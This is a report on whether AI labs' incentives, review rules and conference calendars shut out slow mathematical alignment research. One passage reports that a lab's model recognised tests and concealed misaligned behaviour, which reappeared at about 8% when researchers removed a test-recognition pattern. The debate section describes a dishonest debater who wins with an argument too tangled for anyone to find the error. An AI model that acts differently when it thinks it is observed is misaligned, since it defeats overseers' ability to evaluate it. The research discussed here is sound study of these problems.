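# Whether the working practices of AI labs shut out slow mathematical research on alignment

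## The dispute and the terms it uses

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. All three employ researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as their developers or users intend. The problem applies to today's chatbots and coding agents, and also to superintelligence, an AI system not yet built that would far exceed human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

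Most of the labs' alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Very little of it is mathematics, and people disagree about why. Some think that the way labs organise and reward work prevents slow research, however valuable. Others think the mathematical ideas were not good enough. If the labs' working practices are to blame, a funder who pays mathematicians to work elsewhere may be buying something valuable that the labs cannot produce, but if the ideas are poor, the money is probably wasted.

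### Experiments and theorems

Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast, he described a typical experimental finding. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind had a model, Sparrow, that answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist remarks. After the team trained it on some poetry, Sparrow still answered factual questions without racism, but it would write viciously racist poems.

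This is empirical alignment research. Anyone who reads the poem can see the failure, and the team can change the training data and try again. The experiment does not show how a different and much stronger model would behave.

A theorem can cover a whole class of learners at once. One of the simplest in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a learner can do with a given amount of data, concerns any learner that picks from a finite set H of candidate rules and always picks one that fits all m of its training examples. If

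m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. With a million candidate rules, and ε and δ both at 1%, about 1,850 examples are enough. The proof is short. A rule with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm), and the condition on m pushes that below δ.

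The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works inside, so the result holds even for machines that nobody has built. But it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Sparrow's poems broke that assumption, and a superintelligent system would presumably break it far more often. Much of the mathematical work on alignment is an attempt to prove something useful without that assumption.

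### The mathematical agendas

In this report, a mathematical agenda is a research programme that seeks definitions, theorems or proofs about aligned systems and may go years without a result that anyone could test on a current model. Five such agendas matter to this dispute.

Agent foundations is the attempt to exactly define terms such as "agency", "optimisation" and "intelligence", which most people use loosely. Its proponents, for many years chiefly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, hoped that the right definitions would let designers trust a system even in situations where they cannot test it.

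Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which extends theorems like the one above to agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. It aims to prove that some realistic kind of agent would learn what its user wants and pursue it, and that the damage it does while learning would be limited.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, work on heuristic arguments, trying to formalise how mathematicians reach good estimates without a proof. A heuristic argument about a neural network would predict its behaviour from its internal parameters instead of from samples of its output. This might let researchers estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in testing.

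Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes learning in models such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It measures a model's effective complexity by a number called the learning coefficient rather than by counting parameters. Alignment researchers estimate this coefficient during training to see when new internal structure forms.

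The complexity theory of debate studies a scheme that Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed at OpenAI in 2018, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. If the debaters are perfect, a judge who can check only short steps can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, the class of problems where the judge could check a single written proof. Researchers do not yet know how much of this result holds when the debaters are imperfect.

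Debate is one method of scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help them supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Experiments on debate also exposed a theoretical problem. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his colleague Beth Barnes ran debates at OpenAI between human volunteers over physics problems, in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She fixed one flaw in the rules after another until she found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the error in it, and the honest debater could not persuade the judge by insisting that there must be one. Irving says the problem is easy to write down as a mathematical model but that nobody has a good solution, and he expects other methods of scalable oversight to run into it too.

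### How little of this the labs do

"The labs just aren't doing any theory hardly at all", Irving said in the same interview. He said they used to be somewhat dismissive of theory, and now say they want it but still do not do it. He has worked at two of the three labs, although he left before the most recent generations of models. He also has a stake in the claim, as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation (until recently called Sequent) whose case for existing rests partly on the labs having declined to bet on theory.

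In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett made a similar statement in a short post, "PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment". They wrote it after talking to someone who assumed that much of the AI safety community was working out how to align superintelligence. They listed those who were doing so as the Alignment Research Center, "probably" Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind (its agent foundations work and some of its work on debate), and scattered individuals at universities or on their own, and ended the list with a pair of question marks. They classed most other safety work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, policy, or demonstrations of misbehaviour, as indirect. For scale, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put the number of people in technical AI safety that year at 620 full-time equivalents.

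Nguyen and Barnett soon changed the title of *PSA* to "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment" and called the first version "unnecessarily provocative". They added that much or all of the remaining safety work also aims at aligned superintelligence by a less direct route, that they took no view on whether the situation was bad, and that neither of them works on alignment. They left open exactly where to draw the line, which is debated at length in the replies. The list is best read as two informed people's recollection. It sorts work by how directly it bears on superintelligence, not by how mathematical it is, though most of those listed pursue mathematical agendas. One of them is part of a frontier lab, so it is fairer to say that such labs do "little" of this work than "none".

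Counts of published papers are less impressionistic. The most detailed count for the labs, now two years old, is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one category. Better use of human feedback in training had 31 papers, mechanistic interpretability (the effort to work out a model's reasoning from its internals) had 19, robustness had 10 and safety evaluations had 9. "Safety by design", which includes agent foundations, formal safety guarantees and emulation of the human brain, had 2. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected companies' incentives to stay weak in three categories, including this one.

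Two out of 80 is not an exact count of mathematical papers, though, because the categories follow the approach to safety and not the method. A theorem about debate would be listed under human feedback, where it would be hard to tell apart from papers on training chatbots. The collection also missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers, according to a comment by the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy on Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, a forum post announcing the study. Delaney and colleagues could not include work that labs never wrote up as papers, so they would have missed a small theory team that only circulated internal notes.

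Later counts are less detailed on this question. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covered generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20%) as safety and reliability research, compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%). These figures suggest that the labs do not neglect safety in general, but they may overstate the labs' focus on it. A commenter on *How much of AI labs' research is safety* pointed out that labs keep most of their work on language-model capabilities unpublished. The corporate safety papers were concentrated in model alignment and in testing and evaluation.

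*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to sort every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. Of 55,794 papers, 2,328 concerned AI safety, and 27 of those fell under agent foundations, compared with 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. These figures cover all authors, most of whom have no connection to a frontier lab. Agent foundations is therefore rare at these conferences overall, and the counts do not show that labs publish a smaller share of it than universities do. Some of the scarcity may come from the choice of venues, since much mathematical work on alignment appears on forums and in preprints that the count leaves out. Even so, the shortage extends well beyond labs, so conditions inside them are unlikely to be its only cause.

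### Two senses of "legibility"

Much of the argument that organisation is to blame relies on the term "legibility", which comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott describes how governments rearrange what they govern so that officials can measure it from a distance, for instance by imposing permanent surnames, uniform weights or land registers. His opening case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony from the late eighteenth century. Foresters recorded each wood as a table of its saleable timber, then replaced the old mixed forest with rows of a single species, which were easier to tabulate. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly because the old forest's undergrowth, fungi and insects, which the table left out, had kept the soil fertile.

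A research result is legible if a manager, reviewer or funder outside the speciality can judge its value quickly. A higher score on a well-known benchmark is legible, but perhaps only a few dozen people could say whether a new definition of "agent" is an advance. The legibility filter is the claimed tendency of an organisation to keep projects that produce legible results and drop those that do not, whatever their real value.

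Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, uses "legible" differently in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), applying it to safety problems. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to deploy a system, or allow its deployment, until the problem is solved. They may fail to notice an illegible problem and let deployment go ahead. Dai concludes that solving legible problems can do harm, because it removes a reason to delay deployment while illegible ones remain unsolved. One respondent doubted that leaders stop for problems they can see, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler".

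The two senses of legibility do not always coincide. A lab's leaders might accept that nobody knows how to supervise a system cleverer than its supervisors, and hold a model back for that reason, but be unable to tell whether a three-year project on the complexity theory of debate was going well. Conversely, a team can make steady, measurable progress on a fault that no executive would delay a release over. Dai expects some overlap, since a problem that is obscure to leaders is likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too. But the legibility filter is a claim about projects, so evidence that leaders overlook certain problems does not establish it.

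### Four explanations

The structural explanation is that labs neglect mathematical agendas because of how they organise and reward work. On this explanation, publication cycles, projects built around large amounts of computing power, credit for results on current models, and product deadlines would together shut out slow work regardless of its value, so the same ideas should do better in an organisation without those pressures.

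The quality explanation is that the ideas are unpromising or do not apply to the systems labs build. If so, they would fare poorly even where researchers had plenty of time.

According to the division-of-labour explanation, labs could do this work but sensibly leave it to others and concentrate on what only they can do, such as experiments on the largest models. Delaney and Guest conclude in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps* that governments and philanthropists should fill the gaps that labs leave.

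The learned-experience explanation is Irving's answer to why labs do so little theory. He told 80,000 Hours that experiments have worked so well for so long in machine learning that lab researchers find it hard to trust anything else, and he acknowledges that they might be right.

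## How rewarding visible progress selects research topics

The structural explanation holds only if organisations can lose valuable research without anyone deciding that it is worthless. John Wentworth, who does theoretical research on alignment, describes one way this could happen in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke, who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

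### Alice, Bob and the lab head

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each supported for a few months by a training programme or a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on mislead them. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress on it, and moves to technical work on governance. If she had continued, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed her lack of results and stopped paying her.

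Bob works on debate. After the same few months, he has some tangible toy outputs and feels that he is making progress. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives. But that kind of progress is very hard to measure, while anyone can see Bob's outputs, so he keeps going and his funders keep funding him. After enough rounds of this, most of the people left in the field work on easy problems.

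Nobody in the story behaves badly or makes an obvious mistake. Wentworth himself points out that the story holds equally well if the easy problems are the right ones to work on.

The story is about the whole field, though, and Alice and Bob do not work at labs. If it is right, hard problems should be short of researchers nearly everywhere, which fits the scarcity of agent foundations work at the main conferences. The people at risk are those who have nothing to show for a long time, whether they do mathematics or experiments. Bob's subject has a mathematical theory of its own, and a theorist who could prove a minor lemma every few months would survive as easily as Bob does.

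Wentworth treats labs as a special case. In his hypothetical example, Sam, the head of an AI lab, wants to win the race to human-level AI and needs a safety strategy, either as political cover or because he is sincerely worried but prone to rationalising. He consults two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's view, read loosely, sometimes permits it. Sam makes Paul's view the company's official one, but the version that reaches his staff supports racing more than anything Paul believes. The names plainly refer to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Paul Christiano, but Wentworth gives no evidence that the episode happened.

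Sam selects for convenient conclusions, regardless of visible output. If Eliezer proved a striking theorem in a week, Sam would still ignore it if it implied that the lab should stop. Selecting for convenience might therefore explain which view of the risk a lab endorses. It explains much less of the neglect of mathematics, since Christiano went on to found the Alignment Research Center, which does some of the most mathematical work in the field.

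One could suspect Sam's staff of the same thing. People who believe that ordinary machine-learning research will solve alignment can take interesting, well-paid jobs at labs with a clear conscience. But theorists can have convenient beliefs too. Someone who thinks that only deep mathematics can help avoids the competition in mainstream machine learning, and can spend years on enjoyable problems with little risk that an experiment will prove them wrong. These motives are poor evidence about which side is right. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* accepted that labs have real incentives to think alignment is easy, but thought most of the post was a complaint that other researchers do not share its author's taste for physics-style work.

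The same reviewer objected that much of what Wentworth criticises is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. The objection is partly arithmetic. If one problem is ten times as important as another, but a year's work is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, the year is better spent on the less important problem. Wentworth would presumably answer that progress on the easy problems contributes nothing to aligning superintelligence, so their tractability doesn't matter. The selection model can't settle this disagreement because it includes no assumption about the value of the easy problems.

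The reviewer also cited a comment by Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI. Gao said that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. On this view, having many Bobs is normal and mostly harmless, but that holds only if the people doing good work can continue. In Wentworth's model, they are the most likely to lose their funding.

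Wentworth does not think selection explains everything. A third researcher, Carol, starts on the same problem as Alice and notices that it is hard because, if something interferes with the sensors, people lose the feedback they would use to find and fix a failure. She briefly wonders how to do without that feedback, cannot see where to begin, and turns back to something easier. She justifies the choice afterwards, for instance by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. No funder or manager has intervened, so if most researchers are like Carol, freeing them from reviews would change little. Wentworth therefore mainly proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

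### An invented example

A calculation shows how strong this kind of selection can be. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a lab reviews each project every six months and drops it after two reviews in a row with nothing to show. If a project has the same chance p of a showable result before every review, the probability S(n) that it survives n reviews is

S(n) = p · S(n − 1) + (1 − p) · p · S(n − 2), with S(0) = S(1) = 1.

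The first term covers projects that have a result at the first review and start again with a clean record. The second covers projects that have no result at the first review but have one at the next.

| Chance of a showable result per review | Still running after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 65% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.05% |

After three years, about half the quick projects are still running, compared with about one in 2,000 of the slow ones. This can happen even if no manager dislikes theory. The outcome depends heavily on how many blank reviews the lab tolerates. If it stopped a project only after six in a row, about 26% of the slow projects would still be running after three years.

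The formula does not include a project's value. Suppose half the slow projects would eventually have led to an important theorem and the other half were worthless. Both halves would disappear at the same rate, so an outsider who found no slow projects after three years could not tell which kind they had been. Labs would contain little slow mathematics under either the structural or the quality explanation, so its absence is not evidence for one over the other.

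Blank reviews are evidence of poor quality, but for slow work the evidence is weak. Suppose a good slow project has a 10% chance of a showable result per review, a worthless one has no chance, and the lab initially thinks the two equally likely. After two blank reviews, the lab should still put the chance that the project is good at about 45%. That should fall to 22% only after about six years of blank reviews. The lab would not have learned much about the idea by the second review, though it may still have good reasons to stop then, since salaries and computers cost money.

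### What an employer can measure

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) formally models this problem using an employee who divides her attention between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

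In their model the employee chooses a list of efforts t, one for each task, at a personal cost C(t). The employer receives a benefit B(t) but sees only noisy signals of the effort, μ(t) + ε, and pays a fixed sum plus bonuses at rates α on those signals. The best contract maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

where r is the employee's aversion to risk and Σ describes how noisy the signals are. The last term is the cost of making someone's pay depend partly on luck. The employer cannot choose t directly. The employee picks whatever efforts make αᵀμ(t) − C(t), her expected bonus minus the cost of her effort, as large as possible.

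Suppose a researcher divides her time between an experiment that anyone can score and a proof that nobody can score, and how tired she gets depends only on her total hours. If she earns even a small bonus for the experiment, moving an hour to it from the proof raises her pay without tiring her more, so she has a reason to give the proof no time. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage and rely on her willingness to do some work without a bonus, even though the experiment is easy to measure and she would respond strongly to an incentive. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes for the same person's time.

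Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer dividing tasks between two workers should give the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to the other, even if the two are equally able. Only the first worker should get strong incentives. On this advice, a lab that wanted mathematical research would hire theorists into separate posts on fixed salaries rather than expect people to fit theory around their experiments.

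So the theory does not imply that companies must lose slow work, because an employer who values it can keep it by paying for it differently. If labs have few posts paid this way, either their leaders don't value the work much or something outside the model gets in the way, such as researchers' need for papers that other employers will recognise. The theory also assumes that the employer knows what each kind of effort is worth, but people disagree about the worth of mathematical alignment research.

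### Biologists with time to fail

The economist Gustavo Manso extended this line of theory to research, where people find out which ideas are good by trying them. In his 2010 model, the contract that best encourages untested ideas tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. It helps if the employer can promise not to dismiss someone after a poor start, even if dismissal would then look sensible. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for evidence of this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing two ways of funding American life scientists.

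Most of these scientists depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency. A typical grant lasts three years and pays for a specific project with defined deliverables, and reviewers want to see substantial preliminary evidence before they approve it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, funds people instead of projects. It appoints them for five years and usually renews them at least once. Those it doesn't renew get two more years of funding while they look for other support. The first review is fairly lenient, and each scientist submits only five papers for it, so a long list of minor papers doesn't help.

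Azoulay and colleagues open with Mario Capecchi, who succeeded under the stricter system. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to target individual genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked, and the reviewers who renewed his grant wrote that they were glad he had ignored them. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He has said he would have lost his funding if he had not had good data in time. This is only one case, and it is famous because the project succeeded.

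The study covers 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and follows them to 2006, according to a blog post by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). Because HHMI picks people who are already outstanding, Azoulay and colleagues compared the appointees with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than with average NIH grantees. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the appointees, and compared how each group's output changed over time rather than its level.

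On Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates, HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number among the top 1% most cited by 96%. The appointees also published 35% more "flops", papers with fewer citations than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. They moved to new topics more often, and a wider range of journals cited them. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that the appointees were making riskier bets and were not simply rising stars whom HHMI had spotted. That seems a little generous, because flops stayed at roughly the same share of total output, while the share of top papers rose by about two-fifths.

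The comparison is also limited because HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and statistical matching can only adjust for recorded differences. Appointees may also have had more money, the prestige of the title (which could attract citations by itself), better students and better-connected colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues discuss these alternatives but can't fully separate their effects from the effect of longer deadlines.

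The HHMI scientists published a median of 25 papers in the five years after their appointment, typically from groups of 10 to 25 people. None of them did work resembling the 5% project in the invented example, or that of a theorist who spends three years on a definition. The study is decent evidence that patient funding leads experimental scientists to attempt bolder work, some of which succeeds, but it provides little evidence about whether such funding helps in mathematical alignment research, where nobody gets clear results for years.

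It is also a study of academics. For evidence on companies, Azoulay and colleagues cite Josh Lerner and Julie Wulf (2007), who studied the heads of corporate research laboratories. Where more of these managers' pay was deferred, their firms produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives were unrelated to how innovative the firm was. This is only a correlation, but it concerns the same kind of employer as AI labs.

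### How labs judge research

AI labs do not generally publish their promotion criteria or the proposals they turn down, so it is hard to establish whether they promote people for quick, visible results. The best first-hand evidence is a long post from December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes how it decides which projects to continue.

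The team previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now wants every project to have a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Researchers may explore out of curiosity, but only for a period fixed in advance, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. If they have found no proxy task by then, they should normally move on. Any extension should have its own time limit, and they should not take a second one.

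This is close to the rule in the invented example, but with two weeks instead of six months. Google DeepMind's team allows some exceptions. Researchers can try a new approach to the same hard problem every two weeks, and the periods should be longer where feedback is slow, such as in new model designs. The team would also welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if it verifiably worked on an important task. A mathematical agenda that needs years to try a single approach would still struggle to pass unless its researchers found something to test along the way.

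The team's reasons come largely from its own disappointments. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into parts that researchers hope people can interpret. The team reduced the error in reconstructing the original activity from these parts. It later concluded that it didn't know what a lower error meant, and that in the first six months it had learned little about whether the technique would give it what it wanted. This account from inside a lab closely matches Bob's situation. Wentworth would say that the team had been working where progress was easiest, but the team concluded that it needed a better measure.

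It contrasts this with an episode at Anthropic. The lab's standard tests had found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The team had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort the field had put into them.

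The post denies that the team needs to prove itself useful to Google, which might otherwise explain these rules. The researchers say they have a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact, and that people outside AI companies have argued for a similar approach. Employees could hardly say otherwise in public, but there is some support for their account. Introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead because the technical and practical barriers are too great. The day after the post appeared, Nanda gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which he began with the case studies that had influenced him. If the change came about this way, the team chose to adopt a legibility filter, and its reasons fit the learned-experience explanation.

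Other lab teams are less strict. According to Google DeepMind's post, Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic tends to use objective tasks only as a final check. One project with an outside trainee began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two, still a short time in mathematics, before it produced something useful. The DeepMind researchers think the group's unusually good research taste and early access to new models justify its looser approach.

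### The defence of ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao replied to the DeepMind post four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), stressing that he spoke for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team. He argues that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully. His reason is that future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and a method is more likely to keep working, or at least give warning before it fails, if people know why it works. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until the fault goes away.

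Gao still considers good feedback essential to a healthy field, and he says ambitious interpretability has it. Researchers can test a circuit, a small part of a network that they believe produces some behaviour, by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. In 2022 the best-known circuit for a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models it trained specially to be interpretable.

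Gao also describes an incentive problem. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Someone who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last paper's, and Gao says nobody wants to write that paper. This is first-hand testimony from a researcher at a frontier lab that the appearance of progress affects what people choose to work on. But he blames the field's standards rather than OpenAI, which employed him to do this work, and he proposes that researchers everywhere value rigour more highly.

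One commenter on Gao's post replied that full understanding is unattainable because a large network contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. The commenter added that a more modest goal would hardly differ from the pragmatic one. Another thought that an agenda should count as promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", even if it looks very limited now. Few projects would fail that test after two weeks, but it is also unclear what would lead anyone to abandon one.

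Richard Ngo, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, made a more basic objection in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks that asking how a project will have an impact, or whether it will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. His examples are Newton and Darwin, who could not have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks incremental work could be enough should generally favour it. Ngo's examples have the same weakness as Capecchi's story, because people remember Newton but not the many others who followed their curiosity to no effect. Shah's answer depends on incremental work being enough for superintelligence, which Ngo doubts.

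According to another comment there, the pragmatic approach seemed a particularly good fit for a large lab, partly because its goals can be "somewhat legible". Another commenter, a longstanding critic of mechanistic interpretability, complained that the ambitious version had dominated for years because the community worships its geniuses. If that is even partly right, prestige can keep a slow programme going despite weak results, and rewarding visible progress filters out slow research less reliably than the invented example suggests.

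Despite the two-week rule, Google DeepMind's team says that undirected exploration might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some fraction of the field should ideally do it, though its members disagree about how much to support. The team recommends less exploration at present because it expects too many researchers to choose it anyway, as the kind of work they find most appealing. It admits that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The worry about overcrowding seems misplaced for agent foundations, which is scarce even outside the labs.

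## Publication cycles and the pace of mathematics

Google DeepMind's interpretability team set its own two-week limit, but machine-learning researchers also face deadlines set by conferences. The field publishes its main results at annual conferences rather than in journals. If the structural explanation is right, this favours people who can finish a paper every few months.

### The conference calendar

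For NeurIPS 2026, one of the three main conferences, full papers were due on 6 May and decisions on 24 September, with the conference in December, according to the *Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker*, an unofficial list of events. AAAI, a learned society that runs another large conference, set a faster timetable for the AI Alignment track of its 2026 meeting. Authors submitted papers by 1 August 2025 and heard about first-round rejections on 12 September. Those still under consideration had a week in October to answer their reviewers, and final decisions came on 8 November, 14 weeks after the deadline. Because the big conferences have deadlines at different times of year, authors can revise a rejected paper and submit it to another conference within months.

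This calendar best suits results that a small team can get in about half a year, explain in about nine pages, and defend to a reviewer who has several other papers to read. A new training method with better scores on standard benchmarks fits well. If it works on only two of five benchmarks, the team can still write a paper about those two. Mathematicians can sometimes publish a special case first, but a proof with one step missing is usually worth little.

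A researcher can still work for three years and then submit. Annual deadlines shut out slow work only if someone, such as a hiring committee or a manager at an annual review, counts papers in the meantime. Theorists have yearly conferences too. Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions*, for a deadline of 12 October 2026, set no page limit and require all the proofs, though reviewers may stop reading after 12 pages. Much of learning theory and complexity theory developed around conferences like this, so annual deadlines are compatible with at least some mathematics.

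### How slowly mathematicians publish

Even very successful mathematicians write few papers. *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (American Mathematical Society, 2015) looked at 40 mathematicians who won Sloan Fellowships, awards for promising young researchers, in 2005–2006. Over the previous five years, 70% of them had averaged two or fewer articles a year. So had half of the 22 mathematicians who won Guggenheim Fellowships, which tend to go to more senior people, between 2002 and 2006. Howard Hughes Medical Institute biologists, who have laboratories working for them, typically published about five a year.

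Mathematics journals are also slow. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, timed 2,700 articles from 135 journals. The average mathematics article took 8.2 months from submission to acceptance and 13.3 months from submission to publication. That total was the longest in the sciences (chemistry took 8.9 months), but it was not far above the average of 12.2 months for all fields and was below the 17.7 months for business and economics. These figures exclude time spent at journals that rejected the paper.

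Prestigious journals can take longer. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) tracked how long articles in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, had been available as preprints, which authors post online themselves, by the time they were published. The median gap was at least 526 days in every year from 1996 to 2012. Some of that delay is the authors' choice, because they may wait for comments on a preprint before submitting it. The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025) announced as a major improvement that its *Journal* had cut the time from submission to acceptance from 321 days to 265. The American Mathematical Society requires editors at its own journals to write and explain the delay if they have not reached a decision after 12 months.

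Suppose an experimenter submitted a paper to NeurIPS and a theorist submitted one to a journal on 6 May 2026. The experimenter would get a decision in late September, in time to apply for academic jobs that autumn. If the journal took as long as the averages Björk and Solomon report, it would accept the theorist's paper in mid-January 2027 and publish it that June. Specialists could read the preprint in the meantime. The delay mostly matters to people who can't judge the preprint and wait for a journal to accept it.

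Yet mathematics has long survived these delays, presumably because mathematicians hire other mathematicians and know what to expect. The American Mathematical Society's statement tells people outside the field that quality matters more than the rate of publication, which it calls "often unfamiliar to scholars from different professional cultures". A lone theorist whose managers all trained in machine learning would be at greater risk from slow publication than one in a mathematics department.

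### Late recognition of novel work

A journal's acceptance does not settle how much a paper matters, and for unusual work the answer can take years to emerge. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured this across all scientific fields. They count a paper as novel if its references include two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They took the research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large index of journals (NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* gives the number as 773,311), listed every pair of journals in each article's references, and picked out the pairs that had not occurred since 1980. A new pair counts for more if the two journals are far apart:

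novelty = Σ (1 − cos(i, j)), summed over the new pairs.

Here cos(i, j) is high if papers from 1998 to 2000 tended to cite journals i and j alongside the same other journals. Suppose those papers cited journal A alongside three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal B alongside the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. The cosine is (3·6 + 0·2 + 5·3) / (√34 · √49), or about 0.81, so the first paper to cite A with B scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the earlier papers had cited no journal alongside both A and B, it would score 1.

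One example from Wang and colleagues is a paper that found that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts directly on an enzyme that helps to control genes. The paper cited 42 journals, and nine of the 861 possible pairs of those journals were new. It prompted numerous studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

In the long run, highly novel papers were more likely than others both to be among the 1% most cited and to have very little impact. Their additional success came from readers in other fields, while in their home field they did no better than ordinary papers. According to VoxEU's *Bias against novelty in science*, a summary of the study, highly novel papers were significantly more likely to be big hits from the fourth year after publication. Moderately novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be top cited in the first few years, and had an advantage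 only after at least nine years. LSE's *Bias against novelty in science*, another summary, adds that highly novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Novel papers also take longer to get through review, according to Information Matters' *Higher novelty, longer handling process* (2022), which describes a study of about 700,000 publications.

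This is good evidence for one step in the structural explanation. Evaluations often count citations over two or three years, and an organisation that judged novel papers that way would undervalue them. But novelty in this sense differs from depth or slowness. A theorem that took ten years scores zero if it cites the usual journals. Singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to neural networks, might score well, while much of agent foundations appears on forums that the index does not cover. Wang and colleagues also ignored any new journal pair that nobody used again within three years. They did this to remove trivial combinations and checked their main results against other choices, but the filter probably removed some failed ideas too, which would make novelty look more rewarding than it is.

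### Whether the calendar matters inside labs

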